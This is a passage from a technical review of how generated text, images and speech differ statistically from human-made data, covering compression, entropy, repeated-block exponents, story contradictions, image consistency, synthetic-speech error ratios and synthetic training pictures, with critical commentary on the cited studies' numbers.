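The same program gave mixed results outside this controlled setting. Hadad and colleagues compared 9,279 Wikipedia pages with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which xAI's model Grok rewrites and expands the articles. The Grokipedia pages were more compressible, and the difference was clearest at around 50 sentences. They also compared 20,000 Reddit posts from before 2018 with 20,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. The Moltbook posts were slightly less compressible than the human posts from Reddit.

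Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, also found that generated text was less compressible than human text. They measured 200 texts from a public collection of how-to articles, encyclopedia entries, Reddit posts, paper abstracts and peer reviews. An older model, Bloomz, wrote most of the collection's generated texts. The gzip ratio was 0.587 for generated texts and 0.541 for human ones.

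They then measured the same texts with GPT-2, an early language model, and got the reverse. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's average loss per token, so a lower value means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity averaged 30.2 for the generated texts and 40.0 for the human ones, a difference of roughly 0.3 nats per token.

These two measurements are compatible because gzip can only exploit strings that recur within the document, whereas GPT-2 has learned which words usually follow which. A sentence such as "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday" contains almost nothing for gzip to reuse, but GPT-2 can predict most of it easily. A model that picks likely words but rarely repeats them will therefore produce text that gzip compresses badly and GPT-2 predicts well.

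Text length explains much of the disagreement among the gzip results. A short post contains few recurring phrases, so its compression ratio depends mainly on how often single words recur. Generated documents tend to have a more varied vocabulary than human ones, and Moltbook posts had more unique words than Reddit posts, which makes them harder to compress. In longer texts, stock phrases and repeated sentence patterns accumulate, and generated text becomes easier to compress than human text. Genre also matters, since agents that imitate casual chat are less likely to use the formulaic phrases of an encyclopedia.

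Gzip compression ratios also rank models differently than grammatical counts do. Instruction tuning moved Llama 3 further from human text on grammatical counts but closer to it on compression ratio, probably because base models sometimes repeat the same text in loops, which compress extremely well.

A third measure is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the preceding ones. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) had 18 models write essays on about 1,070 topics, mostly at temperatures of 0.3 to 1.0, with a few runs at 1.5. The human text for comparison came from the Open American National Corpus, which has 11.5 million written words and 3.1 million spoken ones.

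| Text | Estimated entropy rate, bits |
|---|---|
| Human, spoken | 1.26 |
| Human, written | 0.72 |
| Generated, temperatures up to 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Generated, temperatures up to 1.5 | 0.57 |

By estimated entropy, the generated essays are more predictable than human writing, but the estimates are weak. Scharringhausen reports them per word, but the calculation appears to use contexts of up to six characters, so they are probably per character. An alphabet of 45 symbols allows 8.3 billion six-character strings, far more than these corpora can cover, and poor coverage lowers the estimate. For the Mistral models at a temperature of 1.5, the estimate fell below zero, which is impossible for an entropy. The 18 models also wrote about the same topics, so names and facts recur throughout the generated text, which may make it seem more predictable.

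Even at face value, the difference between human speech and human writing (0.54 bits) is about four to five times the difference between human writing and generated essays (0.10 to 0.14 bits). A study that compared generated essays with the whole corpus would therefore mostly measure differences in register.

### Giving people and models the same task

Differences in register and other features may come partly from the writing task. The models in these studies answer a researcher's request, while the human authors wrote for friends, readers or an editor. People asked to write essays about European apples might also sound impersonal and repetitive. Several studies reduce this difference by giving people and models the same task.

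*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares peer reviews of scientific papers by people and by 12 models. The human reviews had the most varied vocabulary, with 73 different words per 100, against 57 to 70 for the models. This is weak evidence that the models' vocabulary is less varied, because the human reviews averaged 155 words and the generated ones 194 to 516, and words recur more often in a longer text. Average word length is less affected by the length of a text, and the models all used longer words, averaging up to 6.6 letters against 5.8 for the human reviewers.

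*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. These differences could arise because people argue from personal experience and a model has none to report. Editing is a stricter test because the author, subject and purpose stay the same. When the researchers asked models for only minimal edits to existing essays, pronouns still fell by 31 to 56% and adjectives rose by 40 to 87%. People who revised their own essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

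Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested the objection most directly. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and compared each continuation with the rest of the original. They also measured how much the style of the human texts drifted between the first part and the second, and used this drift as the unit of measurement on six stylistic dimensions, each of which combines many of Biber's features.

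Most models' texts differed from human writing in the same ways. They were denser in information and used explicit references where a person would write "here" or "then". Setting the temperature to 0 or 1 made no systematic difference, so sampling settings probably explain little of the gap in grammar. The instructions mattered more. GPT-3.5 wrote quite differently with ChatGPT's long default prompt than with a short request to continue the text.

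When the base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, continued the English texts, their style shifted about as much as it does within a text by a human author. The objection is therefore partly right, because a model with a long sample to continue and no assistant role can come close to human style on these dimensions. But most of the instruction-tuned models had the same sample and still did not match human style. Milička and colleagues also found that newer or larger models did not necessarily do better.

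In Czech, a language with far less training text, size and context did not bring any model near the human drift. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a total shift of almost 40 standard errors of that drift, and the worst models in English shifted only slightly more. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the scarcity of training data, because none of the true base models could write usable Czech.

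## Consistency over long spans

Most comparisons of vocabulary and grammar use passages of a few hundred words, too short to show how distant parts of one item depend on each other. Researchers either measure this long-range structure with a statistic that changes with distance or block length, or look directly for parts that contradict each other.

### How far dependence reaches in text

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one symbol reduces the uncertainty about another. Scheibner and colleagues computed it for pairs of characters at increasing distances in real English text. Most of the dependence disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but a weak remainder extends over thousands. In Wikipedia articles, the mutual information is smaller and seems to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters. A topic that lasts for several pages is enough to make distant letters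 slightly related, so the remainder does not mean that one letter directly affects another several pages later.

In text from a process with a short memory, the dependence between two points shrinks by a constant factor with every step of distance between them, so it soon becomes negligible. Dependence in human text follows something closer to a power law, shrinking by a constant factor only each time the distance grows by a fixed multiple, such as ten.

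*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) measured the correlation between proper nouns a given distance apart in generated text. At a sampling temperature of 1, the correlation fell as the distance to the power −0.2, so 63% of it remained at ten times the distance. At low temperatures, it levelled off at a positive constant as the distance grew, and at higher temperatures it fell much faster than a power law. Generated text therefore matched the power-law decline of human text only near a temperature of 1.

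This evidence is limited. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) lists about twenty studies of the decline in human text and far fewer studies of it in generated text. The first two that looked for a boundary temperature used only GPT-2. One of them found the boundary at 0.1, whereas the 2025 paper found it at 0.8 with a similar method.

Another approach is to measure how entropy grows with block length. The entropy of blocks of m characters measures how unpredictable those blocks are. Doubling the block length doubles the entropy in a string of random letters, but entropy grows more slowly than block length in a text that keeps returning to the same names, phrases and subjects.

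### Counting repeated blocks

Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, measured this growth by counting repetitions. The word "banana" contains five blocks of two letters: ba, an, na, an and na. Three of them are distinct, so there are two repetitions. It has four blocks of three letters (ban, ana, nan, ana) and one repetition, and no repeated block of four letters. For a text of n characters,

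D(m) = (n − m + 1) − K(m),

where K(m) is the number of distinct blocks of length m and D(m) is the number of repetitions. *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of about 587,000 characters, has repeated blocks up to nearly 60 characters long. In a shuffled copy of the novel, the number of repetitions drops much more sharply as the blocks get longer.

The raw count depends mainly on the length of the text, so Tanaka-Ishii converts it into a Rényi entropy,

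H(m) = log₂ [Σ p(w)^α] / (1 − α),

where p(w) is the frequency of block w and the sum covers all blocks of length m. With α = 2, this is −log₂ of the chance that two blocks picked at random are identical. Higher values of α give more weight to common blocks. A correction for the limited length of the text then gives an estimate of S(m), the effective number of different blocks of length m. Tanaka-Ishii fitted two curves to it:

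log₂ S(m) ∝ m^β and log₂ S(m) ∝ (log₂ m)^γ.

The exponent β is 1 for a random string. Doubling the block length multiplies log₂ S(m) by 1.32 if β is 0.4 and by 1.41 if β is 0.5. When β is larger, new combinations accumulate faster as blocks get longer, so the text reuses less of its earlier material.

### Stories by four GPT models

Tanaka-Ishii asked four OpenAI models for stories of more than 200,000 tokens, told in 20 parts, and collected 100 from each model. Because the newer models wrote far longer stories than the older ones, Tanaka-Ishii drew a separate set of 100 human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg for each model. The table gives the average exponents for α = 2.

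| Model | Average length, characters | β, generated | β, human | γ, generated | γ, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| gpt-5-mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 | 1.031 | 0.892 |
| gpt-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 | 1.043 | 0.882 |

The human averages stay within a narrow range, while the models' exponents rise from below the human values at gpt-3.5-turbo to nearly match them at gpt-4o-mini and exceed them at gpt-5. By this measure, gpt-3.5-turbo reused more of its earlier material than human authors did, which fits the rising compressibility that Hadad and colleagues found in longer generated passages. The two gpt-5 models reused less than human authors and were the farthest from human text in the table.

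The human exponents are not perfectly stable. Tanaka-Ishii reports a test only between the two longest human sets, and found no significant difference. Judging by the published standard deviations, the shortest and longest sets differ by about three standard errors in β and four in γ. This drift is much smaller than the change across the models, and the length-matched comparison removes most of its effect.

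Each model's stories also resembled each other more than the human texts did. The standard deviation of β was 0.05 for gpt-5 and 0.11 for the matching human texts.

The models compare more favorably with human texts on an older statistic, which uses only the longest repeated block ("ana" in "banana") and fits the growth of its length as (log₂ n)^η. The average η was 3.8 for gpt-3.5-turbo, against 2.9 for human texts of the same length. For gpt-4o-mini it was 2.6, against 2.7. For gpt-5 it was 2.1, against 2.5, which Tanaka-Ishii considers comparable, apart from the wider variation among the human texts. But this statistic depends on a single passage in each text, so a novelist who prints the same letter or song twice changes it completely. The fit also failed for up to 7 of the 100 texts in each human set. The exponents β and γ use repeated blocks of every length, so they can show differences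 that the longest block alone does not.

Tanaka-Ishii attributes the rise to model size, but the experiment can't separate size from other differences between the models. OpenAI has not published their parameter counts, and they also differ in training data and post-training. Only gpt-5-mini and gpt-5 are from the same generation, and between them β fell slightly while γ barely rose. All four models come from one company, and writing a story in 20 separate parts may reduce reuse. The human texts are mostly old, which may account for part of the gap.

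Tanaka-Ishii also collected 30 essays and 30 scientific articles from each model. The exponents again tended to rise from older to newer models, but there were no long human texts of these kinds to compare them with.

### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether plots make sense, which an exponent does not measure, by counting contradictions. The researchers gave 21 systems 2,000 story prompts, most asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checking program based on the language model o4-mini picked out suspicious passages, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. It covered 19 types of error, such as a changed date, a forgotten skill or a character with two names.

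GPT-5 with reasoning did best, with 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one for every eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52. The worst general-purpose model, MiniMax-M1, had 3.4, although its stories averaged only 1,400 words. Parameter count seems to explain little among the open models. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had 0.54, the 235-billion-parameter version had 0.56, and Ring-1T, with about a trillion parameters, had 0.54.

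The true error rates are probably higher than the reported ones, because the checker misses many errors. In a test on 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions, it found 55%, and 88% of its reports were correct. If it performs equally well on ordinary stories, the true rates are about 1.6 times the reported ones. Two professional novelists who checked the same 200 stories did much worse than the checker. The planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones, and o4-mini might overlook the same kinds of error that GPT-5, another OpenAI model, tends to make.

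Li, Guo and colleagues found that the number of contradictions in a story grows roughly in proportion to its length. This is slower than if every pair of sentences were equally likely to conflict. A 12,000-word story has about 16 times as many pairs of sentences as a 3,000-word story, so it would then have about four times as many contradictions per 10,000 words. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConWriter*, using 20 of the same prompts and minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words for stories the model wrote without assistance.

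| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The rate does not rise consistently with length, and in four of the six models it was lower at 12,000 words than at 3,000. However, one contradiction in a 3,000-word story adds 0.17 to the average of 20 stories, so Qwen3.5-Plus's 0.17 comes from a single error. The table can rule out a steep rise, but not a modest one.

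The positions of the errors suggest why the rate stays level. Li, Guo and colleagues measured the distance between the two conflicting statements as a share of the story's length. The average was between 23% and 31% for six of the seven types of error they report, and 5% for the seventh, confusions of narrative perspective. Geographical contradictions had the largest average distance, about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. If a new statement were equally likely to conflict with any earlier point in the story, the average would be 25%. The results for the six types therefore fit a fairly constant chance of error in each new statement, whether the relevant fact is one page back or ten.

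The models were also less certain where they made these errors. In two Qwen3 models, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 12% and 19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. Names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are correct, so some of this difference may come from what the errors are about.

Keeping a separate record of a story's facts reduces contradictions without changing the model. Li, Yang and colleagues built a program that has the model write one scene at a time, stores the established facts, checks each scene against them and rewrites the sentences that conflict. At 3,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's contradiction rate fell from 1.07 to 0.13. At 12,000 words, it fell by only half, from 0.66 to 0.33. The program checks for nearly the same categories of error as the benchmark, which probably favors it. Still, the result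 suggests that at least some contradictions come from the generation procedure and can be fixed without a larger model.

None of these figures includes a human baseline, so they don't show whether people make fewer errors than models. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, compared models with human authors, but only on stories of about 1,000 words. Their detector, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was about as accurate as English students at deciding whether a story contained a continuity error. It flagged 31% of 200 original fairy tales and 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the best model at this task. When models retold another 207 tales in a modern setting, the detector flagged 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model, against 14% of the originals.

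Some of these reports must be false alarms, since the detector also flagged many originals. But the examples Ahuja and colleagues give are real faults. In one tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

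Newer models also have trouble structuring a long story. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write first chapters for 360 prompts. Both did well on tests of clarity and local consistency, but each left the central mystery open at the end of the chapter less than 8% of the time, compared with 32% for a model trained for fiction. The researchers suspect that training for general assistance is the cause.

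### Shadows, reflections and faces

Pictures have long-range structure too. A shadow has to match the object that casts it and the direction of the light in the rest of the scene, even if they are hundreds of pixels apart. Such a mismatch does not show up in local spectra. By 2024, studies by Farid and by Sarkar and colleagues (the latter on projective geometry, the rules of perspective) had shown that image generators often broke physical and geometric rules in otherwise realistic pictures.

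In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) cites this work and tests whether a model assigns a lower probability to an inconsistent picture than to a consistent one. The study covered 25 open generators, 16 for images and 9 for video, with 0.14 to 20 billion parameters. Fukiage added noise to a picture, had each model predict how to remove it, and averaged the prediction error over many noise levels. A higher error roughly means a lower probability.

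The raw error depends mostly on how complicated a picture is. Deleting a shadow can even lower the error, although it makes the scene physically wrong. Fukiage therefore made pairs of pictures by rearranging what was already there. In 140 face photographs, Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth upside down within the face, and showed each face both upright and inverted. In 288 pairs of computer-rendered scenes, Fukiage swapped the shadows or reflections of two objects, or mirrored the central object so that its light came from the wrong side. The two pictures in each pair have almost the same colors and edges, so a difference in error comes mainly from the relationships between their parts. About 250 people rated how natural the pictures looked.

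The models reproduced the Thatcher illusion, in which flipped eyes and mouths look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice in an inverted one. People's ratings dropped by 2.7 standard deviations for upright faces and 1.1 for inverted ones, while the median model's error rose by 2.2 and 0.8. Agreement was weaker in the rendered scenes. Across individual pairs, the correlation between the rise in error and the drop in human ratings had a median of 0.33 among the 25 models and was highest, at 0.64, for the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1.

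Fukiage also compared these results with the logarithm of each model's parameter count. In the table, sensitivity is the average rise in error, and agreement is the correlation with human ratings.

| Change to the picture | Correlation of model size with sensitivity | Correlation of model size with human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth flipped, upright face | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Eyes and mouth flipped, inverted face | 0.70 | 0.59 |
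| Shadows swapped | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Reflections swapped | 0.78 | −0.26 |
| Central object lit from the wrong side | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Larger models were clearly more sensitive to every violation except the wrong light direction, but for reflections this did not bring them closer to human judgment. People rated a slight error in the color of a cube's reflection almost as unnatural as a large one, with scores of 1.7 and 2.2. The five models that agreed best with people on the rendered scenes barely reacted to the slight error but reacted strongly to the large one, with median scores of 0.5 and 2.5.

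The size comparison mixes 11 model families with different training data and designs. Stable Diffusion 1.5, with under a billion parameters, had one of the highest correlations with human ratings of faces, at 0.83. The cleanest evidence on the effect of size comes from JiT, a family of three models trained only on ImageNet. Their correlation on faces rose steadily with size, but the largest model reached only 0.58.

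A model can give each impossible shadow a lower probability than a correct one and still draw impossible shadows often, because there are many more ways to get a shadow wrong than right. Fukiage compared the results with public quality rankings but did not check generated pictures for errors. Among 11 image models, those whose lighting results matched human judgments more closely also tended to win more blind comparisons of their pictures (rank correlation 0.83). For faces, the correlation was only 0.19. The rankings depend on many qualities besides consistent lighting, so they are only indirect evidence about shadow errors.

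The timing of these effects matches the order in which diffusion models build a picture, layout first and detail last. In all 25 models, prediction error on the rendered scenes agreed best with human ratings at a noisier stage than the one where it was most sensitive to the changes. If people's judgments depend mainly on layout, as Fukiage suggests, extra work on the last denoising steps would do little to correct a misplaced shadow.

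The nine video models received a single still picture repeated for 17 or 21 frames, so their results concern consistency within a frame, not whether a room looks the same after the camera turns away and back.

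## Studies that vary scale

The GPT models that wrote long stories and the 25 image and video generators differed in more than size, and scaling-law experiments measure only the loss. A few studies compare models of different sizes, or at least different generations, and measure something more specific than the loss. The most controlled of these studies concern synthetic speech.

### An error ratio for synthetic speech

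*Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2022) estimates how far synthetic speech is from real speech. The researchers trained one speech recognizer on synthetic speech and another on real recordings with the same speakers and sentences, then tested both on real speech. A recognizer's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in its transcripts divided by the number of words spoken. Dividing the rate of the recognizer trained on synthetic speech by the rate of the one trained on real speech gives an error ratio, which is 1 if the synthetic speech was as useful for training as the real speech.

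The ratio can reveal a lack of variety that listeners miss. People say the same sentence at different speeds and pitches, in quiet or noisy rooms. A synthesizer that always reads it in the same pleasant way may get excellent ratings, but a recognizer trained on its output won't have learned to handle the variation in real speech.

The first synthesizer that Minixhofer and colleagues tested had error rates of 48.6% and 13.3%, a ratio of 3.66. Giving it realistic values for the pitch, loudness, speed and other properties of each sentence lowered the ratio to 3.55. Adding echo and background noise to the finished audio lowered it to 3.31. The echo and noise, which helped more, require neither a larger model nor more recordings.

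In *Beyond Oversmoothing*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2024) varied the amount of speech used to train the synthesizer from 100 to 5,000 hours, keeping the network design and the number of training steps fixed. They compared training that minimizes squared error, which pushes the output toward an average pronunciation, with diffusion, which can learn several ways of saying the same sentence. The table gives the error ratios for the training sets with the fewest speakers at each size.

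| Hours of training speech | Speakers | Diffusion | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 8.07 | 3.62 |
| 250 | 60 | 3.09 | 2.58 |
| 500 | 125 | 2.29 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1.58 | 2.45 |
| 2,500 | 625 | 1.52 | 2.42 |
| 5,000 | 1,531 | 1.50 | 2.42 |

The recognizers trained on real speech had error rates of 9.6% to 10.0% throughout, so nearly all of the change comes from the synthesizer. With 100 hours, the diffusion model produced speech so poor that a recognizer trained on it got 78% of words wrong. The diffusion model's ratio then fell steeply up to 1,000 hours and hardly at all afterwards. The squared-error model stopped improving at about 500 hours.

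More speakers also helped the diffusion model, but the gains were smaller with more data. At 250 hours, going from 60 to 150 speakers lowered the ratio by 20%. At 2,500 hours, going from 625 to 1,531 speakers lowered it by 4%, to 1.46, the best result in the study. Doubling the speech to 5,000 hours with the same number of speakers brought no further gain, with a ratio of 1.50.

### Why parity would take a million hours

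Minixhofer and colleagues describe the curve with two power laws added together. With D for the hours of training speech,

error ratio = A · D^−α + B · D^−γ,

where A and B are fitted constants. The first term describes the phase in which more speech teaches the synthesizer the basics. The second describes a phase in which, by their account, the limited complexity of the synthesizer holds it back. For the diffusion model, α is 1.86 and γ is 0.06. Doubling the data therefore divides the first term by 3.6 but reduces the second by only 4%. Once the first term has become negligible, progress almost stops.

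The formula can also be used to estimate how much data a ratio of 1 would require. Starting from 1.46 at 2,500 hours, the slow term reaches 1 when the data have grown by a factor of 1.46^(1/0.06), or about 550, to 1.4 million hours. Minixhofer and colleagues put the requirement at a million hours or more, far more than any open collection of speech contains. The 1.4 million figure is rough, since the rounding of γ alone allows anything from 0.8 to 2.4 million, and optimistic, since it assumes that the slow improvement never stops. For the squared-error model, γ is 0.01, and the same calculation gives about 10³⁸ times as much data, which is unattainable in practice.

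The experiment varied only the data. Every synthesizer was the same size and trained for 500,000 steps, so a larger network or longer training might have lowered the plateau.

Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2024), in *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data*, kept the training speech at 100 hours and doubled the width of the synthesizer's layers, which roughly quadruples the number of weights in them. They trained three kinds of recognizer on the resulting speech. The table gives word error rates on real recordings.

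| Recognizer and test recordings | Trained on real speech | Standard synthesizer | Double-width synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based network, clean | 7.5% | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| Attention-based network, difficult | 18.9% | 37.6% | 30.5% |
| Hybrid network, difficult | 15.0% | 26.2% | 22.1% |
| Older statistical model, clean | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.5% |

The wider synthesizer reduced the first ratio from 1.9 to 1.4, so adding parameters helps when data are scarce. The improvement held on sentences outside the training set, although the attention-based network's error rates were all higher on those sentences. The comparison covers only two sizes, which is too few to fit a curve.

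The same synthetic speech gave a ratio of 1.9 for the attention-based network and 1.2 for the older statistical model, so the ratio depends on the recognizer as well as on the speech. The ratio also improved as the synthesizer grew, even though the synthesizer's held-out loss, the average error of its predicted spectrograms, only fell from 0.376 to 0.373. The error fell clearly only on the training speech. A developer looking only at the held-out loss would have concluded that the extra parameters did not help.

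Architecture can matter as much as size. In *On the Problem of Text-To-Speech Model Selection for Synthetic Data Generation*, Rossenbach, Schlüter and Sakti (2024) trained five speech synthesizers on the same 100 hours of speech, changing only the decoder. Speech recognizers trained on the synthesizers' output got 9.4% to 13.8% of words wrong on clean speech, against 5.1% for one trained on real speech. The synthesizer with the highest automatic naturalness score produced the worst recognizer.

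### Speech synthesizers since 2024

Newer studies have used better synthesizers without repeating the scaling experiment, and most still find a gap. Kim, Agarwal and Cerina (2026), in *Understanding Frechet Speech Distance for Synthetic Speech Quality Evaluation*, started from Whisper-tiny, a small recognizer that OpenAI had already trained on plenty of real speech. Its error rate on clean recordings was 9.19%. Further training on 100 hours of real speech lowered this to 6.51%, while training on synthetic copies of the same sentences lowered it to 7.81% with the best of four synthesizers, about half the benefit. On more difficult recordings, the real speech helped slightly and the synthetic speech made the recognizer worse. The ratio of synthetic-trained to real-trained error on clean recordings is 1.2, but it isn't comparable with the earlier ratios because of OpenAI's initial training on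 real speech.

In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-TTS to make synthetic versions of telephone calls to a bank. A speech recognizer adapted to 54 hours of real calls had an error rate of 8.68%. Adding a synthetic version of every call left the rate at 8.74%. When the researchers first added the echo of real rooms to the synthetic calls, the rate fell to 8.01%. The size of this improvement is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run, and neighboring mixtures of real and synthetic speech sometimes differed by 0.4 points in no clear order.

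The synthetic calls were too clean, though their voices differed more from one another than the real callers' voices did. They scored 4.36 out of 5 on an automatic quality measure before the echo was added and 1.34 after, while the real calls scored 2.08. Echo and noise were also the most effective addition in 2022, although the two results come from synthesizers several years apart.

Real speech is also harder to recognize than synthetic speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recognizer trained on synthetic children's voices got 2.1% of words wrong on synthetic test recordings and 16.4% on real ones.

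The lack of noise in synthetic speech is an advantage when the goal is to generate clean speech. In *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained synthesizers instead of recognizers. They concluded that synthetic speech has great potential to be better training material than real speech because it lacks the flaws of real recordings.

### Newer image models make worse training pictures

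Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to pictures in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, using 13 open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 500 pictures for each of 200 kinds of object, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", with only the name as a prompt. For each model, the researchers trained a new classifier of the same design on the 100,000 pictures and tested it on real photographs and on new pictures from the same model. The table leaves out three fast variants.

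| Source of training pictures | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on its own new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
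| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest model was the best source of training pictures, and one of the two newest was the worst. The decline in between was less steady than this suggests, since the 2023 models averaged 30.5% and the 2024 models 29.6%. The closest test of size alone is Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose large version did worse than its medium one. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same downward trend when they used five of the models to train networks to locate objects or trace their outlines.

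Newer models follow prompts more accurately, and a classifier trained on real photographs usually recognizes what their pictures show. But many newer models place the object in the center, in sharp focus, against a blurred or plain background. A classifier trained on 500 such pictures of goldfish recognizes similar pictures very well but fails on a snapshot of a murky tank. Classifiers trained on pictures from the fast variants, which generate a picture in 4 steps instead of 50, did even worse. Accuracy fell from 30.5% with SDXL to 10.3% with its fast variant.

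Adamkiewicz and colleagues used three kinds of test to look for the missing information. The first separated shape from texture by comparing classifiers that learned from depth maps, which show only how far away each point is, with classifiers that saw only patches of 9×9 pixels, which are too small to show shapes. The gap between training on generated and on real pictures was much narrower for the depth maps than for the patches, so the generators reproduce shapes better than textures.

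The second test used pictures reduced to either their coarse or their fine detail. Coarse detail from the generators was nearly as useful as the complete pictures, but fine detail was clearly less useful. Part of the loss comes from the decoder. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the real photographs through the encoders and decoders of three models and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70%. With fine detail alone, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 37.1% for SDXL and 37.7% for Flux. These models date from 2022, 2023 and 2024, and accuracy on fine detail fell by about the same amount for all three.

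The third test measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated picture among their near neighbors. A related measure, density, counts how many generated pictures lie close to the real ones. Classifiers did better with generators that had higher coverage and lower density. Many of the poor generators had high density, which means their pictures cluster around a few typical cases.

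Much of this is due to the prompts. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences and used these captions as prompts. Coverage and accuracy rose, most of all for models that had done badly with names alone. Newer models were no longer at a disadvantage, so they can produce varied pictures, but the prompts need to specify what should vary. The captions barely improved texture and fine detail. Captions of real photographs are also a best case, because someone who needs generated pictures usually has no real ones to describe.

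In 2024, prompting with a caption still looked like an optional improvement. According to Adamkiewicz and colleagues, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and a 2023 paper showed that Stable Diffusion produces better training pictures from a short caption than from the object's name alone. Also in 2024, Geng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the model's pictures did worse than classifiers trained on photographs retrieved from Stable Diffusion's own training data. This comparison measures the distributional gap more directly, because the model was supposed to imitate that data.

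The number of pictures matters too, but it can't replace variety in the prompts. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues made five pictures from each of 100 captions instead of one from each of 500, results worsened more for models that depend on captions, such as Qwen-Image, than for the others.

### Model size and writing style

In the register study, the number of parameters did not determine which model wrote most like people. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) tested the link between size and style statistically in 13 models, ranging from one with 410 million parameters to commercial systems of undisclosed size. Each model wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 prompts, such as a request to analyze the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. A program counted 24 features, including semicolons, numbered lists and the phrase "delve into", and divided the rate of each by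 its rate in a sample of training text. Each model's score was the average of its 24 ratios. Scores ranged from 1.1 for the smallest model to 105 for the instruction-tuned version of OLMo with a billion parameters.

The rank correlation between model size and score was 0.21 (p = 0.49), and Mahapatra concludes that training matters more than scale. Thirteen models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4, a moderate improvement with size, to 0.7, a strong deterioration.

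The result is even harder to interpret because it pools different kinds of models. Treating the three commercial systems as tied for largest reproduces the published correlation of 0.21, and leaving out the extreme OLMo model raises it to 0.44. Among the five base models, the correlation is 0.6, so the larger ones tended to be further from the training text. Among the five open instruction-tuned models, it is −0.5. Five models are too few to trust either number, but opposite trends in two groups can cancel out and leave a pooled correlation near zero.

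The score also depends heavily on the reference text. OLMo's 105 comes mostly from section headings, which are about 2,100 times as frequent in its output as in Dolma, the collection it trained on. Headings are nearly absent from the Dolma sample but about 800 times more common in the Pile, which Mahapatra used for most of the other models. Measured against the Pile, OLMo's rate would be only 2.6 times too high. The prompts also all ask for expository essays, while the reference text ranges from chat to computer code. Mahapatra regards this mismatch as a main cause of the extreme ratios. It would affect a model of any size.

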